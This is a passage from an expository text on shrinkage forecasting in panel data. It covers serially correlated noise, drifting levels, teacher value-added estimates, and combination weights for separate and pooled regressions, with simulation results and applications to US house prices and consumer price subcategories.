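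The damage is smaller if the manager only wants to forecast next month. Some of this month's luck will persist, so the covariance between the own mean and the next outcome is 2.88 instead of 2, and the best weight rises to 0.75. The weight of 0.87 is still too high, but using it raises the MSFE only from 2.84 to 2.90. So the mistake matters mainly for judging a person's long-run level, or for forecasting so far ahead that the present luck has worn off.

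For next month's forecast, using the plain average adds more error than using the wrong weight. If each month can have its own weight, the best weights are 0.11 for the oldest month, 0.05 for the middle one and 0.61 for the latest, and the MSFE falls to 2.49. This is below σ² = 3, the minimum when the coming month's noise is unpredictable.

The forecaster can detect serial correlation by comparing covariances across people. Under this pattern, the outcomes have variance λ² + σ² = 5, covariance 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 between neighbouring months, and covariance 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 between months two apart. The drop from 5 to 3.5 equals σ²(1 − ρ), and the drop from 3.5 to 2.75 equals σ²ρ(1 − ρ). Dividing the second drop by the first gives ρ = 0.5, which then gives σ² = 3 and λ² = 2. The second drop would be zero if the noise were independent. The calculation needs at least three months of data and many people.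 With 100 salespeople and normal data, the second drop of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.32.

### A separate weight for each past month

The level itself can also change. Let A_it be unit i's level in period t. The forecast is now

μ + w₁(Y_i1 − μ) + … + w_T(Y_iT − μ),

with a free weight on every past observation. Let Λ be the matrix of covariances between a unit's levels in different periods, Σ the same for the noise, and c the list of covariances between next period's level and the level in each past period. If the noise is unrelated to the levels and next period's noise is unpredictable, the excess error is

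λ² − 2w′c + w′(Λ + Σ)w.

This is a quadratic in the weights, and setting its derivative to zero gives

(Λ + Σ)w = c.

If the level is constant, every entry of Λ and c is λ², so each month gets the same weight, λ²/(Tλ² + σ²), which is 2/9 for Ana's three months. If the noise is serially correlated and the target is the next outcome, c must also include the covariance between past and future noise. The weights of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.61 come from this case with serially correlated noise.

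For drift, take two months of data with λ² = σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.8 between levels in neighbouring months, and 0.8² = 0.64 between levels two months apart. The equations are

2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.64 and 0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8.

The solution is a weight of 0.19 on the older month and 0.32 on the newer one. With a constant level, both weights would be 0.33. Drift lowers both because it makes past results less informative about next month, and it lowers the older month's weight more because the level has had longer to change since then. If μ is 10, a salesperson who sold 12 and then 14 gets a forecast of 11.7, and one who sold 14 and then 12 gets 11.4. With a constant level, both forecasts would be 12.

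How much this matters depends on the length of the history. The table uses the same drift and a large panel. The third column uses the common weight that the moment recipe would give for such a panel. The pooled mean has an excess error of 1 in every row.

| Months of history (T) | Excess error, best separate weights | Own mean with the common weight | Own mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
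| 3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

With two or three months of data, ignoring the drift adds almost no error. The moment recipe partly corrects for it, since a drifting level makes a person's months less alike and so lowers the estimate of λ². With a year of data, the plain average is a poor summary whatever its weight. Discarding the first ten months and shrinking the average of the last two cuts the excess error from 0.86 to 0.63. Longer records help little, even with the best weights. In an endless history, those weights are 0.30 for the latest month and 0.15 for the one before, halving again for each earlier month, and the excess error is still 0.60.

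### Estimating the weights

Λ and Σ are unknown, but the forecaster does not need them separately. Their sum is the covariance matrix of the outcomes, which can be estimated directly from the panel. The list c is harder to estimate because it involves a period that has not happened yet. Estimating it requires assuming stationarity, meaning that the covariance between two periods depends only on how far apart they are.

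With stationarity, the weights come from a regression across units. For a panel of three months, regress the third month on the first two. Then apply the coefficients one month later, to the second and third months, to forecast the fourth. The oldest month drops out of the forecast, because nothing in a three-month panel reveals how strongly outcomes three months apart are related. (A formula for the decay, such as 0.8ᵏ, would bring it back in.)

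Estimating each extra weight adds forecast error. In the example above, estimating one more coefficient from N people adds about 1.62/N to the error, while weighting the two months separately lowers it by about 0.011 compared with the best single weight on their average. Separate weights therefore forecast better only with about 150 people or more. For a smaller sales force with a short history, the common weight is better even if levels drift.

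Stationarity fails if people change systematically. New salespeople may improve quickly for a few months and then level off, so months 1 to 3 are a poor guide to months 2 to 4. The regression then projects the early improvement into a period when it has stopped.

### Teachers whose effects change

Kwon's *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in March 2026, gives a general version of these rules. A unit's data are a list of estimates, one per period, such as a teacher's average effect on each year's class. The method replaces the whole list y_i by

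μ + Λ(Λ + Σ_i)⁻¹(y_i − μ).

The matrix Λ(Λ + Σ_i)⁻¹ replaces the weight λ²/(λ² + v). Each period's estimate moves toward the pooled average but also uses data from the unit's other periods, with more weight on those strongly correlated with that period. If the level is constant, every entry of Λ is the same and the formula reduces to the usual weighted average of the unit's own mean and μ.

Kwon chooses the μ and Λ that minimize an unbiased estimate of the squared error, as Xie and colleagues do for a single λ², rather than estimating them conventionally as a mean and a covariance matrix. The resulting estimator reaches the lowest mean squared error in its class, which includes the conventional shrinkage estimators. This holds without any assumption about the distribution of the unit effects, which may be skewed or correlated over time.

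The method also needs an estimate of the noise matrix Σ_i. For teachers, this comes from the spread of pupils' scores within a class, because each yearly estimate is an average over many pupils. A salesperson has only one number per month, so separating the variance of that month's noise from the variance of the level requires a further assumption. The method also needs many units, because Λ has T(T + 1)/2 different entries to estimate, which is 6 for three periods and 55 for ten.

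The estimator improves the estimates for past periods, but forecasting takes a further step because there are no data from period T + 1 to estimate the error with. Kwon therefore assumes stationarity for the one-period-ahead forecast. Under this assumption, the relation between the last observed period and the periods before it also holds between the next period and the latest periods, as in the regression for the sales force.

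A well-known estimator of value-added, a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, is a special case. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) study value-added with school and tax records for more than one million children. They first remove the part of each score that pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics predict, then average the remainder by class. They forecast a teacher's result in one year from the same teacher's classes in other years, using weights that solve (Λ + Σ)w = c, with covariances that depend only on the number of years between two classes. The forecast shrinks toward zero because the scores are measured relative to what is expected of the pupils.

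In practice, teachers differ in how many classes they have taught and how large those classes were, so they need different weights. In an online appendix, Chetty and colleagues explain how to compute these weights, separately for mathematics and English and for elementary and middle schools. To measure a teacher's quality in a given year, they use classes from later years as well as earlier ones, but a forecaster has only the earlier ones.

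Their main finding is that value-added models that control for pupils' earlier scores forecast teachers' effects without appreciable bias. On average, teachers with a predicted effect of a given size have that effect, which is the property Bühlmann wanted for insurance premiums. Forecasts with this property don't necessarily have the smallest possible error. For example, the pooled mean also has this property but is useless for telling teachers apart.

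Putting the same weight on every teacher's own mean does not change their ranking, but weights that differ by year can. With the weights from the two-month example, a teacher whose results were 4 points below average and then 2 points below gets an estimate of −1.4, and a teacher with the same results in the opposite order gets −1.7. A school that dismissed the teachers with the lowest estimates would dismiss the second teacher before the first, although their averages are equal.

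### Weights when there are predictors

The forecaster may also have predictors, such as the number of enquiries in each salesperson's district. Each person then has a regression with an intercept and slopes of their own, and the pooled forecast uses one regression for everybody. Pesaran and colleagues derive the best weights for mixing the two. As before, h/T is the excess error of the separate regressions, and Δ is the excess error that the pooled regression makes by ignoring differences in the coefficients. The best common weight on the separate regressions is

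(Δ − ψ/T)/(Δ + h/T − 2ψ/T).

The new term, ψ/T, is the average product of the two forecasts' errors, excluding the coming period's noise from both. It is zero if the predictors are strictly exogenous (unrelated to the noise in every period). If the only predictor is an intercept, Δ is λ², h is σ² and ψ is zero, so the weight is W = λ²/(λ² + σ²/T).

The weight can also differ between units. Write z for the list of unit i's predictors in the forecast period, including a 1 for the intercept, Ω for the covariance matrix of the coefficients across units, and Q_i for the average of zz′ over the unit's history. The individual weight is

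z′Ωz / [z′Ωz + (σ_i²/T) z′Q_i⁻¹z].

The numerator is the variance across units of the true forecast at these predictor values. The denominator adds the noise in the unit's own regression there. With only an intercept, z and Q_i are 1 and Ω is λ², so the formula gives λ²/(λ² + σ_i²/T), the individual weight W_i. The formula requires strictly exogenous predictors and coefficients that are unrelated to them.

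Unlike W_i, this weight depends on the situation in the forecast period. Suppose a salesperson has six months of data and σ² = 3. Enquiries are measured in standard deviations from their average. Across salespeople, the levels at the average number of enquiries have variance 2, and the slopes have variance 0.5 and are unrelated to the levels. The table gives the excess errors if all variances are known.

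| Enquiries, standard deviations from average | Weight on own regression | Own regression | Pooled regression | Best mix | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

In an unusual month the forecast depends more on the slope, and six months of data give only a rough estimate of one person's slope, so the weight on the person's own regression falls. If the slopes varied as much as the levels do, with variance 2, the weight would stay at 0.80 in every row.

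The method in the last column shrinks each unit's coefficients rather than its forecasts. It moves the intercept 20% of the way toward the average intercept and the slope 50% of the way toward the average slope, whatever the value of enquiries. A mix of two forecasts has to shrink the intercept and slope by the same percentage, so it does slightly worse. The two methods are the same when each unit has only one coefficient.

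Last month's outcome is another possible predictor, commonly used to deal with persistence. But units with more persistent outcomes also have more variable outcomes, so the coefficients are related to the predictor by construction, and ψ is no longer zero. Pesaran and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a model in which each outcome is β_i times the previous one plus noise of variance 1, with β_i spread evenly over an interval of width 1. The excess error of pooling, Δ, is 0.12 if the interval is centred on 0.3 and 0.21 if it is centred on 0.49. The coefficients are equally spread out in both cases, but the second interval includes units that are close to a random walk, and one common coefficient fits them badly.

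### The estimate of Δ when T is small

To use these weights, the forecaster has to estimate Δ. Pesaran and colleagues use the average squared gap between the separate and pooled forecasts. Each gap is the true difference between the unit and the average plus the estimation error in the unit's own regression. They do not subtract the noise this error adds to the average, which is also present when the model has only an intercept.

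Their appendix expands the square. Their claim of consistency for fixed T relies on each unit's coefficient estimates being unbiased. Unbiasedness makes the products of true differences and estimation errors average out across units, but the squared estimation errors still average h/T. With many units, the estimate therefore tends to Δ + h/T. In the introduction, they say more cautiously that estimating the combination weights requires T to grow.

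As before, the remedy is to subtract the estimate of h/T and use zero if the result is negative. Without this correction, the common weight tends to a value above one half in any large panel where the coefficients differ, even if the best weight is much lower.

### Simulations with 20 to 100 periods

Pesaran and colleagues compare the methods in simulated panels of 100 units, with 10,000 repetitions. Each outcome depends on the previous outcome and one other predictor. The noise is skewed, and its variance differs between units. The table shows the average MSFE relative to that of the separate regressions when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means, so a value below 1 is an improvement. Only the intercepts differ between units in the first three columns of numbers, while the slopes also differ greatly in the other three.

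| Forecast | Intercepts differ, T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Slopes differ too, T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |
| Random effects | 0.733 | 0.924 | 0.971 | 1.274 | 1.504 | 1.529 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Common weight | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.855 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
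| Individual weights | 0.800 | 0.957 | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.963 | 0.993 |

The random effects model uses the same slopes for all units and allows only the intercepts to differ. It is the most accurate method when the slopes are equal and one of the worst when they differ. The last three methods gain less when the slopes are equal but never do worse than the separate regressions. Their advantage is large with 20 periods and almost gone with 100, when each unit's own regression is already precise. Individual weights do best when the slopes differ and there are 20 periods. Unlike a common weight, they can adjust to each unit's noise and predictors.

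When the predictors are at their means, the other methods improve less on the separate regressions. With T = 20 and only the intercepts differing, the relative MSFE is 0.864 for the pooled regression, 0.913 for the common weight and 0.935 for empirical Bayes. Results for 1,000 units were similar, so the length of the history matters much more here than the number of units.

With only three months of sales instead of T = 20, a person's own regression with an intercept and two slopes fits the data exactly and leaves nothing from which to estimate the noise, so it gives no usable separate forecast for the mix. The practical choice is to estimate one set of slopes for everybody, subtract what the slopes predict from each outcome, and shrink each person's average remainder with the ordinary weight W, which is Goldberger's predictor again. The simulations suggest that this is a good choice if people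 differ mainly in their levels but may be a poor one if their slopes differ too.

### House prices and consumer prices

In their first application, Pesaran and colleagues forecast the quarterly change in real house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. The predictors are the area's own change in the last quarter and the average changes in areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. Each forecast uses the previous 60 quarters, and there are 128 forecasts per area, from 1991 to early 2023. The columns on the right give the share of areas in which a method beat the area's own regression, and the share in which it was the best or the worst of the eight methods compared.

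| House prices | Relative MSFE | Beats own regression | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own regression | 1 | – | 1% | 57% |
| Pooled regression | 0.920 | 61% | 12% | 16% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Common weight | 0.920 | 94% | 16% | 0% |
| Individual weights | 0.921 | 94% | 4% | 0.6% |

The second application forecasts monthly inflation in 187 subcategories of the US consumer price index. The predictors are inflation lagged one, two and twelve months and some economy-wide indicators, and each regression again uses 60 observations. Each series has up to 599 forecasts, starting in 1973.

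| Consumer prices | Relative MSFE | Beats own regression | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own regression | 1 | – | 0.5% | 44% |
| Pooled regression | 0.878 | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.892 | 98% | 39% | 0% |
| Common weight | 0.930 | 73% | 13% | 0% |
| Individual weights | 0.897 | 97% | 20% | 0% |

For consumer prices, the pooled regression has the lowest average error in the table but is less accurate than the own regression for more than half of the series. Its gains must be concentrated in a few series with large errors, which dominate an average of squared errors. In tests on individual series, the pooled regression was significantly more accurate than the own regression for 35 series and significantly less accurate for 60. Empirical Bayes was significantly more accurate for 134 and significantly less accurate for none.

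For house prices, the corresponding figures are 60 areas against 6 for the pooled regression, 209 against 2 for empirical Bayes, and 240 against none for individual weights. Someone who needs a decent forecast for every unit therefore has a much stronger reason to mix than someone who looks only at the average error, because pooling alone can still produce a very poor forecast for an unusual unit.

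Individual weights did clearly better than the common weight for consumer prices but no better for house prices, probably because noise differs more across consumer prices than across metropolitan areas. For example, the price of petrol is far more volatile than the price of a haircut.

The common weight is less accurate than the pooled regression for consumer prices and only ties with it for house prices. The best common weight cannot do worse on average than either forecast it combines, because it could be set to 0 or 1. In both applications the pooled regression beat the separate ones, so the best weight on the separate regressions was below one half. The noise left in the estimate of Δ would push the estimated weight above one half, which fits these results. Ordinary estimation error in the weights could also contribute, and the coefficients may have changed over five decades. A forecaster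 can check how much of the gap closes after subtracting h/T.

When the predictors were close to their sample averages, an area's own regression was the best method for 27% of the metropolitan areas, compared with 1% over all periods. Pooling was then 16% worse than the own regressions for house prices, while empirical Bayes and individual weights were still about 4% better. For consumer prices, individual weights had the lowest average error in such periods, 3% below the own regressions.
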